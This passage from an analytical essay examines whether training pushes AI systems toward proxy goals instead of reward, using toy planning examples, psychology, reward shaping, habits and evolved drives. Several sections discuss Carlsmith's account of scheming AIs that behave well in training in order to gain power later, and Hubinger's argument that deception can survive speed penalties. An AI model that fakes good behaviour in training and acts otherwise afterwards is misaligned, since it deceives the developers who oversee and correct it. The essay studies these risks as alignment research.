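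The deadline may also be unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10,000 checks, the agent receives a signal when it arrives, and waiting for it carries no penalty. The agent can then find the route to the fuel station first and use any remaining time to plan the whole trip. This policy scores 0.964 on average, because the agent has a good answer early and sometimes replaces it with a better one. Always heading for fuel scores 0.947, and the fallback policy scores 0.955. Always planning scores only 0.344, since the deadline usually arrives before the agent finishes the plan. Under the best of these policies, the agent works out the reward whenever it has time, and it doesn't need to detect exceptions.

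None of this requires the agent to aim at reward. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as an external definition of the designer's problem. They say some agents may represent it explicitly, but that this is "by no means required".

### Heuristics and limited resources in people

Psychologists have used similar reasoning to explain how people think. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose deriving human heuristics from the best use of limited time and mental resources. They define the best heuristic for a situation as the one that maximizes the expected utility of its result minus the expected cost of running it. For example, a person who wants to win at least $5 might take the second of seven gambles without looking at the rest, because all of its payoffs are above $5.

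In their account, thinking has an *opportunity cost* because time and effort spent on one decision are not available for later ones. The delivery agent could face this cost even without an explicit charge for computation. Suppose it has 100 deliveries to make in a day and is limited to 65,610 checks in total. If it always plans the whole trip, it runs out of checks after ten deliveries. If it always heads for fuel, it uses 2,700 checks and makes about 95 deliveries. With the fallback policy, it uses about 45,000 checks and makes all 100. But if the limit is only 10,000 checks, the fallback policy runs out after about 22 deliveries, while heading for fuel still completes about 95.

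Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and development have usually solved this optimization problem already, so people can rely on a simple rule instead of solving it each time they make a decision. This is very close to the idea of proxies as pre-computation. But their view doesn't favour rules without fallbacks, since people may also have heuristics for choosing between heuristics.

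An agent can use only a limited number of such rules. Lieder and Griffiths argue that a separate heuristic for every situation would take far too many resources, partly because choosing between them is difficult. Suppose the delivery agent had 20 proxies and ran a separate check of 100 end points for each one in every episode. With a penalty of 0.00001 per end point, those checks would be worth running only if exceptions occurred in more than about 2.1% of episodes. A system with many proxies might therefore keep fallbacks only for those that fail most often or lose the most reward when they fail.

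Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, that is, how well they make these trade-offs. They cite research on perceptual decisions in which people gathered more information before answering than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required. Selection for efficiency evidently doesn't always remove unnecessary computation.

### Using a proxy as a subgoal

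An agent can also use a proxy to save computation while still aiming at reward. Suppose the road beyond the fuel station has junctions, so the agent has to choose among three moves at each of the remaining five steps. Planning to the station takes 27 checks, and planning from there to the customer takes 3^5 = 243. The total is 270, about 4% of what planning the whole trip at once would take.

If the second search finds no route, the agent plans the trip from scratch. With closures in 5% of episodes and a penalty of 0.00001, it scores about 0.994. It finds closed roads while planning, so it doesn't need a separate check for them. It must still represent the goal of reaching the customer, which an agent whose only goal is fuel would not need to do.

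*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of this kind of planning. Its example is someone going from work to the post office who finds it easier to plan a route through a familiar café. The model adds the length of each part of a plan to the running time of the search that found it. The best set of subgoals is the one that gives the lowest total on average over the tasks in an environment. At every stage the planner can skip the subgoals and head straight for the goal.

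Whether a subgoal reduces an agent's work depends on how the agent searches. Correa and colleagues found that, in a simple grid, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the work for two systematic search methods but increased it for a random walk. A random walk may well reach the goal without passing through the subgoal, so requiring it to visit the subgoal makes the search longer.

They also tested the theory on 806 people, using 30 networks of connected locations. The theory explained people's choices of subgoals better than rival theories of what people ought to choose. A simple heuristic of preferring locations that lie on many of the shortest paths between other locations explained the choices even better. The full theory gives a reason to use this heuristic, but identifying those locations exactly still takes a lot of computation.

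Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, show how training could work out in advance which locations are useful to pass through. They trained small neural networks to predict shortest paths between pairs of locations. When several paths were equally short, the networks tended to choose those that ran through the locations people prefer, even though all the shortest paths had appeared equally often in training. The effect was small but consistent, and it also appeared on layouts that were absent from training. Networks trained on random routes, or on routes that visited every location once, did not develop this preference. Li and McClelland describe the preference as "cached" in the weights, so the trained network doesn't have to work out which locations are useful.

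Early in training, the networks' preference for popular locations was stronger and sometimes led them to put those locations on paths where they didn't belong. It weakened as the networks learned the correct answers for more pairs. The mistakes Li and McClelland show are on pairs held out of training, but the networks were trained on other pairs among the same locations, so training could still correct the preference. The networks also always received the destination as input, while a policy trained by reward usually doesn't.

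## Why training would favour cheap computation

Unlike the delivery example, ordinary training has no penalty for computation. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps to improve its score. Two networks that always produce the same outputs get the same score, however much computation each does internally.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in his report *Scheming AIs*, which is about systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system has to reason from its distant aim to the conclusion that it should score well, which other systems needn't do. Carlsmith describes two ways this could put it at a disadvantage in training. The extra reasoning might lower its reward by using up resources that the task needs. Gradient descent might also favour fast networks even where speed makes no difference to reward, though Carlsmith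 mentions this only as a possibility.

The same distinction applies to a system that works out its reward at run time. Most of the plausible pressures towards proxies affect reward.

### Limited computation per output

Many networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers. A calculation that needs more layers than the network has can't finish, and one that fits may still use up layers that another calculation could have used. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as an implicit penalty on running time.

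Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a network would lose by first deciding to aim for a good score. Suppose the network has 1,000 layers and can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision takes ten steps, and the network does nothing useful until then, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. He calls this estimate "very initial and hazy". The loss would be smaller if the network could reason about its score in parallel with its other work, or remember the decision. The loss could be much larger for a system that has to work out what earns reward. If this took 1,000 steps, it would use a tenth of the computation.

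But reasoning about reward only hurts performance if the task needs the computation it uses. If the task needs only 200 of a network's 1,000 layers, the network can reason about reward in the other 800 without doing worse at the task. Hubinger and colleagues point out that networks also have more time to finish a calculation if they can store intermediate results and return to them. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer are an example.

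### Charging for written reasoning

These models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes another pass through the network. Developers have trained frontier models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 with rewards for correct mathematics or logic, and responses often become significantly longer during this kind of training. If longer reasoning produces more correct answers, rewarding correct answers favours more computation.

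A developer who wants shorter reasoning can limit the number of tokens or deduct a little reward for each one. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and each token reduces it by 0.00002, so that 5,000 tokens reduce it by 0.1. If a model uses 30 of those tokens to work out what the grader will accept, it loses 0.0006. Training would favour dropping those 30 tokens only if they raised the chance of a correct answer by less than 0.06 percentage points. If the model needed 1,000 tokens for the same task, they would have to raise that chance by two percentage points to make up for the lost reward.

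A length penalty strongly favours proxies only where reasoning about reward takes up a lot of text. It doesn't penalise computation inside the model's layers, so a model could respond by doing the same reasoning there without writing it down.

Small savings in computation may be too slight to influence training. Carlsmith says that a difference of 0.1% could easily be swamped by other factors, such as how much room a model gets to write its reasoning or how early developers stop training. In the example above, suppose that answer lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens. It would then take about 35,000 answers with the 30 extra tokens and 35,000 without them for the difference in average length to reach two standard errors. Gradient descent doesn't involve significance tests, but the same variation in length would obscure the saving during training.

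### Mistakes in long derivations

Reasoning about reward can also introduce mistakes, which lower the score even if training does not penalise computation. Suppose each step of a derivation is correct 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake loses the reward. If mistakes are independent, a five-step derivation succeeds about 95% of the time and a twenty-step derivation about 82%. A proxy that earns reward in 95% of episodes then does better than any derivation of more than five steps.

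If each step is 99.9% accurate, the derivation can have up to 51 steps before the proxy does better. This source of pressure should therefore weaken as systems become more accurate, unless the derivations they need grow longer at the same rate.

Carlsmith considers another way in which indirect motives could lower performance. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for pay that he will use to make paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the one who loves it, who may have developed many small preferences and habits that make him good at the work. But he notes that people with purely instrumental motives often do very well, and he gives the argument little weight. The argument would in any case favour goals close to the rewarded task, so it gives no reason to expect a brick stacker to care about something that merely tends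 to go with bricks.

### Short programs and fast programs

Almost all training methods probably have some bias towards simplicity, according to Hubinger and colleagues. Designers can add such a bias by penalising large parameters, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without this penalty. A function is simple in this sense if it has a short description, but a short program can take a long time to run. For example, a few lines of code can find the thousandth prime by testing one number after another. A table of the first thousand primes gives the answer almost immediately but is much longer than the code.

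Hubinger and colleagues expect a bias towards short descriptions to favour learned optimizers, such as a program that can solve any maze, and a bias towards short running times to favour stored answers instead of search.

It is less clear whether simplicity favours proxies over reward. Hubinger and colleagues argue that there are many possible proxies, so some will usually be simpler than the reward. They expect the difference to be especially large when a system's inputs contain little information about how to earn reward. Carlsmith doubts that such savings matter much in a system that already has the relevant concepts. He estimates that representing a concept like honesty, or pointing to it, takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. That share is a thousand times smaller than the 0.1% of computation in his other estimate.

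A bias towards simplicity could even count against proxies if a system needs many of them. "Aim for reward and work out the rest" may take less space to store than twenty separate goals, although it takes longer to carry out. A single proxy that works almost everywhere can be both short and fast, in which case the biases towards simplicity and speed both favour it.

Gradient descent also doesn't always find the short program. Addition has a short general method, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reports that language models rely heavily on a small set of neurons for basic arithmetic. Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the numbers and outputs answers that fit it.

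The game of Nim shows a similar gap. Players take turns removing tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. A simple, efficient algorithm finds the best moves, but Zhou and Riis report in *Impartial Games* (2022) that agents trained in the style of AlphaZero struggled with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 tokens. The agents quickly mastered a variant in which each player has separate heaps, which removes the need to reason about parity (whether a number is odd or even). *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that language models trained on written-out search procedures learned to memorize and verify answers, but not to search.

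How easily training can find a solution is therefore separate from how short or fast the solution is. Training might find a proxy more easily than a way of working out the reward, even if the proxy saved no computation.

### Two effects of a time penalty

Designers might try to prevent learned optimizers by penalising running time. Hubinger and colleagues call this a "double-edged sword" because of the trade-off Shah described, in which the penalty leads to fewer learned optimizers but a larger share of them aim at proxies. Training may then select a system that follows a proxy even where one that aims at reward would score higher without the penalty.

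A penalty could raise or lower the number of systems with proxy goals. Suppose that without one, 40 out of 100 training runs produce learned optimizers, and a quarter of these, ten, aim at proxies. With a penalty, only 15 runs might produce learned optimizers. If 80% of those aim at proxies, the number with proxy goals rises to twelve, but if half do, it falls to seven or eight. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real shares.

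Hubinger examines a stronger version of the penalty in a forum post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. The deceptive systems he considers behave well in training in order to be selected, then behave badly afterwards. They need time to check whether training is over, so one might hope that the fastest solution to a task would never be deceptive. For his argument, Hubinger takes the fastest solution to be the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves the task.

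His argument against this hope goes as follows:

1. For some sets of tasks, such as classifying images according to whatever examples come with them, the fastest approach may be to learn a policy and then run it. Storing a separate answer for every task becomes too expensive as the number of tasks grows.
2. The smallest circuit for such a set then contains a learning procedure. This procedure has to find policies quickly, but the policies it finds need not be the fastest ones.
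3. If it finds a deceptive policy for even one of the tasks, the whole circuit behaves deceptively on that task.
4. One can combine all the tasks into a single large task, whose smallest circuit is then deceptive.

A commenter objected that building the right policy into the circuit would be faster than searching for one, so the demand for speed should remove unnecessary search just as it removes unnecessary deception. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where a general search procedure seems hard to beat because there are so many such functions. The commenter accepted that a table of answers wouldn't work there, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to be faster than learning.

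Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is, so it also applies to any other property of a policy, including pursuing a proxy. If the fastest learning procedure finds a policy that pursues a proxy on one of the tasks, requiring the whole circuit to be fast doesn't prevent this. But the result is conditional, because Hubinger doesn't prove that any set of tasks meets its assumptions. He concludes that a time penalty cannot be a complete solution, though it might be part of one.

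### What training can learn first

Training may also favour proxies because a network can learn to pursue them earlier. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts currently do, so a part that is useful only in combination with others may not develop until they have. A system that pursues a proxy needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy, and one that pursues reward through the proxy also needs a model of how the proxy affects reward. For example, knowing that fuel helps with deliveries is of little use to an agent that can't yet find fuel. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect learned optimizers to become competent at pursuing proxies first, and then "possibly" to become better aligned with the reward.

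They call this an informal argument, and it depends on the system's computation dividing neatly into such parts. But networks often learn simple regularities before more complicated ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined more than 1,400 copies of language models saved at different points in training. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour on individual words: how common a word is, how likely it is to follow the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. As training continued, the models' predictions reflected increasingly long sequences of preceding words.

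In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025), a network learned to raise numbers to a power and give the remainder after dividing by a number up to 100. It mastered a few small divisors, including 2, 4 and 10, within the first 100 rounds of training. Accuracy on 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23, later jumped from 20% to 100% at the same time. One natural explanation is that the network had learned something all four needed.

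*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* offers more direct evidence that a missing part can delay learning. While its performance seems to stand still, a transformer often has a partial solution and is slowly learning which parts of its input to attend to. Intervening on this attention significantly changed how long the plateau lasted.

However, a heuristic that saves a calculation at run time can still be harder to learn, so models don't always learn heuristics first. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* describes two methods language models learned for tracking a series of rearrangements. The method that relied partly on a parity heuristic took longer to learn than the other and did worse on long sequences.

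### Heuristics in Nim and how long they last

In *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, Villani, Daniels and colleagues studied how language models learn Nim. They chose the game because its best strategy, which involves calculating remainders, is known exactly, and because they could list the plausible shortcuts in advance. These shortcuts are coarser versions of the full strategy.

A simple version of Nim shows what such a shortcut could look like. Two players take turns removing one to five tokens from a single heap, and whoever takes the last token wins. The best move is to leave a multiple of six, so a player facing 16 tokens should take four, leaving 12. A player who can only work out multiples of three will narrow the choice to taking one or four, and will be right half the time by guessing between them.

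Villani and colleagues observed models getting stuck at intermediate heuristics during training. They could also implant particular heuristics, or get the models past them, by changing the *curriculum*, the order and selection of training examples. What a model learns on the way to a strategy therefore depends on its early training examples as well as on how much computation the finished strategy takes.

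Whether further training removes these early solutions matters for the argument about proxies. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, studied this in networks that read a long series of rearrangements and had to identify the result after each one. In one task, four objects could end up in any of twelve arrangements, which fall into three classes of four. Counting how often each rearrangement occurred is enough to find the class, but finding the exact arrangement also requires knowing the order in which they occurred.

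At positions 17 to 100 in the series, a small transformer identified the right class 99.96% of the time but found the exact arrangement only 24.98% of the time. It had learned the class and was in effect guessing among its four members. The same kind of network reached 99.26% exact accuracy on an eight-state task in which order made no difference.

Much longer training did little to change this. In a related task with 24 arrangements in two classes of twelve, Zhang and Li trained a transformer for five million updates. At the end, it reliably gave exact answers only for about the first nine positions. At positions 17 to 100, it chose the right class 99.67% of the time, but when it did, it found the exact arrangement only 8.28% of the time, about the one in twelve expected from guessing within the class.

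Recurrent networks, which carry a stored state from each step to the next, sometimes got further. Zhang and Li trained three networks of the same recurrent type to track arrangements of five objects. The networks narrowed the possibilities from 120 to 60, then 12, then 3, and two went on to learn the exact arrangement. So whether an early solution lasts depends on both the network and the amount of training.

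The transformers may have stayed stuck because the corrections from different examples almost cancelled out. Each example pushed the network towards one member of the class, but other examples pushed it towards the others. At position 40, the combined push was only 0.8% to 3.3% as large as it would have been if all the examples had pushed in the same direction. Zhang and Li changed the training signal to get around this, but that didn't extend the range of exact answers. They leave open whether the cancellation causes the plateau.

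These results show that a partial solution can persist through a great deal of training even when it gives the wrong answer most of the time, and training has much less to correct in a proxy that usually earns reward. However, the networks predicted answers and had no evident goals, so the results don't show that proxy goals would last as long.

Carlsmith suggests that a system could store a conclusion such as "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour, gradient descent might fix this proxy in place and remove the reasoning and the goal that originally led to it.

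## Stored values, habits and evolved drives

A system that stores "do well in training" keeps the result of a calculation without the steps that led to it. Many reinforcement learning algorithms store results this way, and so do animals when they form habits. Evolved drives such as hunger are similar. These cases differ in what is stored and in whether anything corrects it once it stops being true.

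### Value functions

A *value function* stores, for each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Rewards that arrive later count for less, because each further step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. *Temporal-difference learning* builds the estimates from experience. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, the algorithm makes this change:

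V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for that step, and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one that uses the reward just received and the stored value of the next state. Each update uses only the next step, because V(s′) already summarises the rewards that usually come later.

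Suppose the delivery agent learns by taking the same route every time, with all its values starting at zero and γ set to 0.9. The first delivery raises only the value of the last place before the customer. The second also raises the value of the place before that. The fuel station is five steps from the customer, so its value first rises on the fifth delivery. After many deliveries, it settles at about 0.66 if the road is always open, or 0.62 if the road is open 95% of the time. The agent can then choose to head for the station by comparing the stored values of the three places it could go next, instead of checking 6,561 sequences of moves.

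*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) compares stored values to the secondary rewards of animal psychology, things that become rewarding because they predict food or another basic reward. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) similarly notes that reinforcement learning agents can come to prefer certain subgoals by storing their value.

Whether fuel is then a final goal depends partly on whether the agent is still learning. Suppose the road closes for good, and the agent gives the road a value of zero as soon as it sees the closure. If α is 0.1, each wasted trip lowers the station's value by a tenth, so the value halves after about seven trips. Fuel is still an instrumental goal for this agent, though its value changes slowly. If training has ended, nothing lowers the stored value, so the agent keeps driving to the station and fuel acts like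 a final goal.

### Learned reward models

A value function estimates the reward still to come, while a *reward model* estimates how the scoring procedure would score a given outcome. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a system that combines a learned reward model with a search procedure written by programmers. The system ranks its plans by the reward the model predicts for their outcomes, so it doesn't have to reason about who does the scoring or what would please them.

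This weakens the premise that deriving a goal's worth from the reward takes a lot of computation. Some computation is still needed, because the system has to predict an outcome before the model can score it. In the delivery example, a reward model can score each of the 6,561 end points with little computation, but it doesn't reduce their number. If the agent also has a value function, it can search three steps ahead and rank the 27 end points by predicted reward plus stored value. It then plans for reward with about as much computation as an agent that pursues only fuel, so training is unlikely to favor the fuel-seeking agent for saving computation.

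Training a model to predict reward can also pick up differences that training a policy misses. In the lamp example, an agent that counts button presses scores the same as one that wants light. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that the ten-second delay before the reward is enough to distinguish the lamp from the button. A model that predicted reward at the moment of the press would be wrong, and training would correct it even though the error did not harm the agent's behaviour.

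But training does not fully determine what a reward model predicts outside the training distribution. In the mazes with red doors, "doors earn reward" and "red things earn reward" predict the same scores. More computation at run time cannot settle which is right, because the model lacks the information to distinguish them. A system could therefore consult its reward model at every step and still head for the wrong object. That failure would come from the correlation between redness and reward, not from the amount of computation required.

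### Goals that suit a limited planner

If working out the reward takes more foresight than an agent has, a different goal might earn it more reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea directly. They separate the designer's reward, which measures how well the agent does, from an internal reward, which the agent uses to choose its actions. The *optimal reward problem*, which Singh and colleagues had defined a year earlier in an evolutionary setting, is to find the best internal reward:

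R* = argmax over R of E[designer's return when the agent pursues R]

"Return" means reward accumulated over time, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The designer's own reward is normally one of the candidates for R, so the best internal reward does at least as well as the designer's.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It sees the whole grid but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the next worm can be eight steps away. When it plans fewer steps than that, a bird rewarded only for eating often can't find a plan that reaches food, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added an internal reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current state, which makes it explore systematically until a worm comes within range. At some horizons, this bird ate at least as much as one that was rewarded only for eating and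 planned two steps further ahead. The advantage disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps, because it could then always find the worm.

The gains were larger in another version, where the bird could plan without a limit but could see a worm only when standing on it. The best internal reward gave far more weight to novelty than to eating (0.989 against 0.147), and with it the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. The bird ate almost none when rewarded only for eating, while an agent that kept track of where the worm might be ate 0.1153 per step.

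*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to 25 Atari games. Before each move, the planner simulated 100 possible continuations of up to 100 frames each. A neural network added a bonus to the game score during planning, and training adjusted the network according to the actual score. The bonus significantly improved results in 18 of the games.

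In Q\*Bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, the average score rose from 2,706 to 47,599. A player who goes off the edge loses a life, but only after a long fall during which the score doesn't change. The network learned to penalise moves that lead over the edge, so the planner didn't have to search far enough ahead to reach the lost life.

Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues gave the original planner more time too, either to look 200 frames ahead or to simulate 200 continuations. These two slower versions scored 6,444 and 4,456 in Q\*Bert. The planner with the bonus beat both in 15 of the 18 games where the bonus had helped. In Asterix, however, it scored 60,353, while the version that looked further ahead scored 99,728.

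This is good evidence for one step of the pre-computation argument, that a limited planner can earn more true reward by planning for something other than that reward. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training would give a system such a goal. In the Atari experiments, training could change only the bonus, so everything learned about the game had to be stored there. A network in which every part can change might instead store the same knowledge as a value function or a set of reflexes. The planner also kept the game score as part of its goal.

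A different internal reward can still work in a new environment. In a third experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird's model of its world was wrong about a dark room in the middle. The best internal reward made the bird avoid places that its model predicted badly. When they used the same reward in a world where a fan blew the bird away from its food, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 under a reward tuned for that world and 0.0335 under a reward for eating alone. Avoiding what it couldn't predict helped the bird in both worlds, for much the same reason.

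### Subgoal rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding the delivery agent for reaching the fuel station can turn a means into an end, a mistake that Marklund and colleagues warn about. If the bonus is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, an agent one step from the station can earn a discounted total of about 1.09 by passing through it and delivering, but 2.63 by leaving the station and coming back forever.

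Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, how to avoid this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives each state a number, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 0.5 at the station and 0 elsewhere, arriving adds 0.45 to the reward and leaving subtracts 0.5. Leaving happens one step later, so discounting reduces its penalty to 0.45, and the round trip adds nothing overall.

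The same cancellation happens on every route. Over n steps, the discounted additions sum to

γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

because everything in between cancels. As n grows, the first term shrinks to nothing, provided that Φ is bounded. The second term depends only on where the agent starts, so the additions change the total for every policy by the same amount. Whatever policy was best before is still best.

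For a planner that looks only n steps ahead, the first term doesn't vanish. It adds a stored score for the state where each plan ends. Without that score, a delivery agent that looks three steps ahead would see no reward, and all its plans would tie. If Φ holds the values from temporal-difference learning, the plan that ends at the station scores highest. The agent heads for fuel, as a proxy-follower would, although delivering is still the best policy under its reward.

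Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, report a more general version of this link. For many planning agents, any rule for scoring the end points of plans can be replaced by an internal reward that produces the same behaviour, though the reverse is not always true. So an agent that plans for reward using stored estimates can behave exactly like an agent with a different goal. Telling them apart would require knowing how the stored estimates arose or what would change them.

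The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, so it applies only to an agent that can find that policy. It also requires that a state's potential be added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Ordinary training does not make a learned preference for fuel take that form.

### Habits in animals

Psychologists use *outcome-devaluation* experiments to test whether an animal acts on stored values. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by following it with an injection that makes the rat ill. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it cannot learn from new results that pressing is no longer worthwhile. If the rat presses because it expects food and wants it, it should now press less.

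In experiments that Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less once the food was no longer attractive to them. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still found the food attractive. Overtrained rats refuse the food itself, so they have the information that would make them stop, but they don't use it when they choose whether to press.

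Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has two ways of valuing an action. It can plan, by working through what the action would lead to, or it can look up a stored value of the kind that temporal-difference learning produces. Planning uses new information immediately, but errors build up over a long chain of predictions. A stored value is unreliable at first and becomes more accurate with experience. In their account, the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain.

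A made-up example shows how this could produce a habit. Suppose planning always has an estimated error of 0.07, and a stored value has an estimated error of 1/√n after n rewards. After 100 rewards the stored value's estimated error is 0.10, so planning controls the rat's behavior. After 500 it is 0.045, so the stored value takes over. If the food then becomes worthless, the stored value is badly wrong, but its estimated error stays low because the rat has had no new experience at the lever, so the habit continues.

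Stored values take control here because they have become more accurate, which is a separate advantage from using less computation. The account also predicts that planning keeps control of actions close to the reward, such as reaching into the food tray, because a short chain of steps leaves little room for error. Overtrained rats do tend to stop reaching into the tray even while they continue to press the lever.

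The rat has a fallback like the delivery agent's in the earlier example, but nothing at the lever triggers it. The habit is therefore a poor model of a new final goal. The tests do not show that the rat would plan in order to press levers, and a rat can stop pressing if it gets the chance to learn from new results.

### Compressed goals in people

Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when people have to work out whether a result counts as a success. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. The feedback was sometimes a plain "+1" or "+0" and sometimes one of two abstract images. When it was an image, a label at the start of the trial identified the goal image.

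Molinaro and Collins propose that people at first hold the goal in working memory, where it takes up room that they need for learning the keys. With consistent experience, they find a short rule such as "all goal images are purple", store it in long-term memory and apply it automatically. Six experiments tested parts of this account:

| Experiment | What it varied or tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
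| 1 | One to four pairs of images in a block | Accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose |
| 2 | Whether one feature or three together identified the goals | Accuracy was higher when one feature was enough |
| 3 | New images on every trial | 67% correct, against 80% with points |
| 4 | The same two images throughout | 77% correct, against 80% with points |
| 5 | How often the same images returned | No consistent effect |
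| 6 | Whether an image kept its label | 62% correct with constant labels, 55% with changing ones |

In the second and most informative experiment, participants saw each goal image equally often in both conditions, so familiarity cannot explain the difference. The advantage came from being able to replace a list of cases with one short rule. People who recognised successes faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in that condition, which fits the idea that easier evaluation leaves more capacity for the task. This is the closest the human evidence comes to showing that following a proxy frees resources for better planning.

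In the fourth experiment, participants also rated how much they liked the two images. They liked them about equally before receiving any instructions, but by the end they preferred the goal image by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale. An image that had only signalled a correct answer had become somewhat attractive in itself, though the ratings don't show that anyone would work to see it once it stopped signalling success.

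The experiments also did not test what participants do when a purple image stops being the goal, which is the case that matters most here. The short rule was always right. Molinaro and Collins suggest testing whether rules that leave out information cause systematic errors with new outcomes. They compare their result to what philosophers call "value capture", in which people drift towards a simple measure and away from the richer values it stands for.

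### Evolved drives

Evolution selects organisms roughly by how well they pass on their genes, which biologists call fitness. People mostly care about other things, such as food, company, sex and avoiding pain. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as carrying out adaptations that raised fitness in the past rather than pursuing fitness itself.

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate why proxies save computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, they would have to infer that eating, cooperating and staying uninjured help them do it. A child who stubbed its toe would have to realise that the injury slightly reduced its chance of reproducing twenty years later, instead of simply disliking the pain.

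No child could learn from experience how a stubbed toe affects the chance of ever having children. If it lowered that chance from 50% to 49.99%, detecting the difference at two standard errors would require comparing about 200 million children who stubbed a toe with 200 million who didn't. Pain avoids this problem because it arrives immediately and covers many kinds of injury. Evolution could select for pain by its combined effect on survival across those injuries, without isolating the effect of stubbed toes.

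Singh and colleagues built a small simulation of how selection might produce a drive. An agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step when it isn't hungry. Water doesn't add to fitness directly, but the agent can't eat when it's thirsty. The agent learns by *Q-learning*, a form of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each state.

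Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 internal rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward penalized thirst. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. The size of this penalty mattered a good deal. Under some other rewards, the agent spent far more time free of thirst but gained less fitness because it valued drinking too much.

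The food and water changed position between lifetimes, but agents always had to drink before eating. Selection therefore put the need to drink first into the reward, and each agent learned the positions for itself. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same division when they say that a proxy needs a stable causal relationship with reward. In the simulation, however, the drive helped an agent learn faster. This gives little evidence of how much computation the agent would have saved after it had learned.

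Real drives also include some exceptions. For example, a burger loses its appeal after a large meal. According to Molinaro and Collins, some theories define the reward for eating as how much it narrows the gap between the body's current state and the state it needs. Without discounting, an animal with such a reward gains nothing by starving itself to enjoy the next meal, because it loses as much reward by getting hungry as it gains by eating. This resembles potential-based shaping. Hunger is thus a proxy with a simple check for one of the most common cases in which more food does no good.

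### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. One difficulty is that it is unclear what a drive corresponds to in a machine. They treat evolution as the training process and fitness as the reward, so a taste for food is a proxy inside the trained system. But evolution acts on genes, and a brain then learns for decades from signals such as pleasure and pain. In the framework of Singh and colleagues, those signals are the reward, and evolution corresponds to the designer who chose it. On that reading, somebody who eats too many sweets is following a misspecified reward, and habits are a closer parallel to a policy's learned proxies than hunger is.

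It is also unclear whether drives evolved because they required fewer resources than a goal of maximizing genetic fitness. Early humans had no way to represent genetic fitness. As Hubinger and colleagues note, their senses gave them no evidence that DNA existed or that their actions affected how much of it they passed on. The genome would have had to contain instructions for building a model of genetics into the brain. If that was out of reach, the evolution of drives is weak evidence that evolution favors less demanding goals when both kinds are possible.

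Language models learn about reward, training and grading from ordinary text. Even GPT-3 could adjust its answer to a particular reviewer when it had information about that reviewer's beliefs. A model that already has the concept of a grader doesn't need further training to create it. This removes an obstacle that may have been decisive for early humans.

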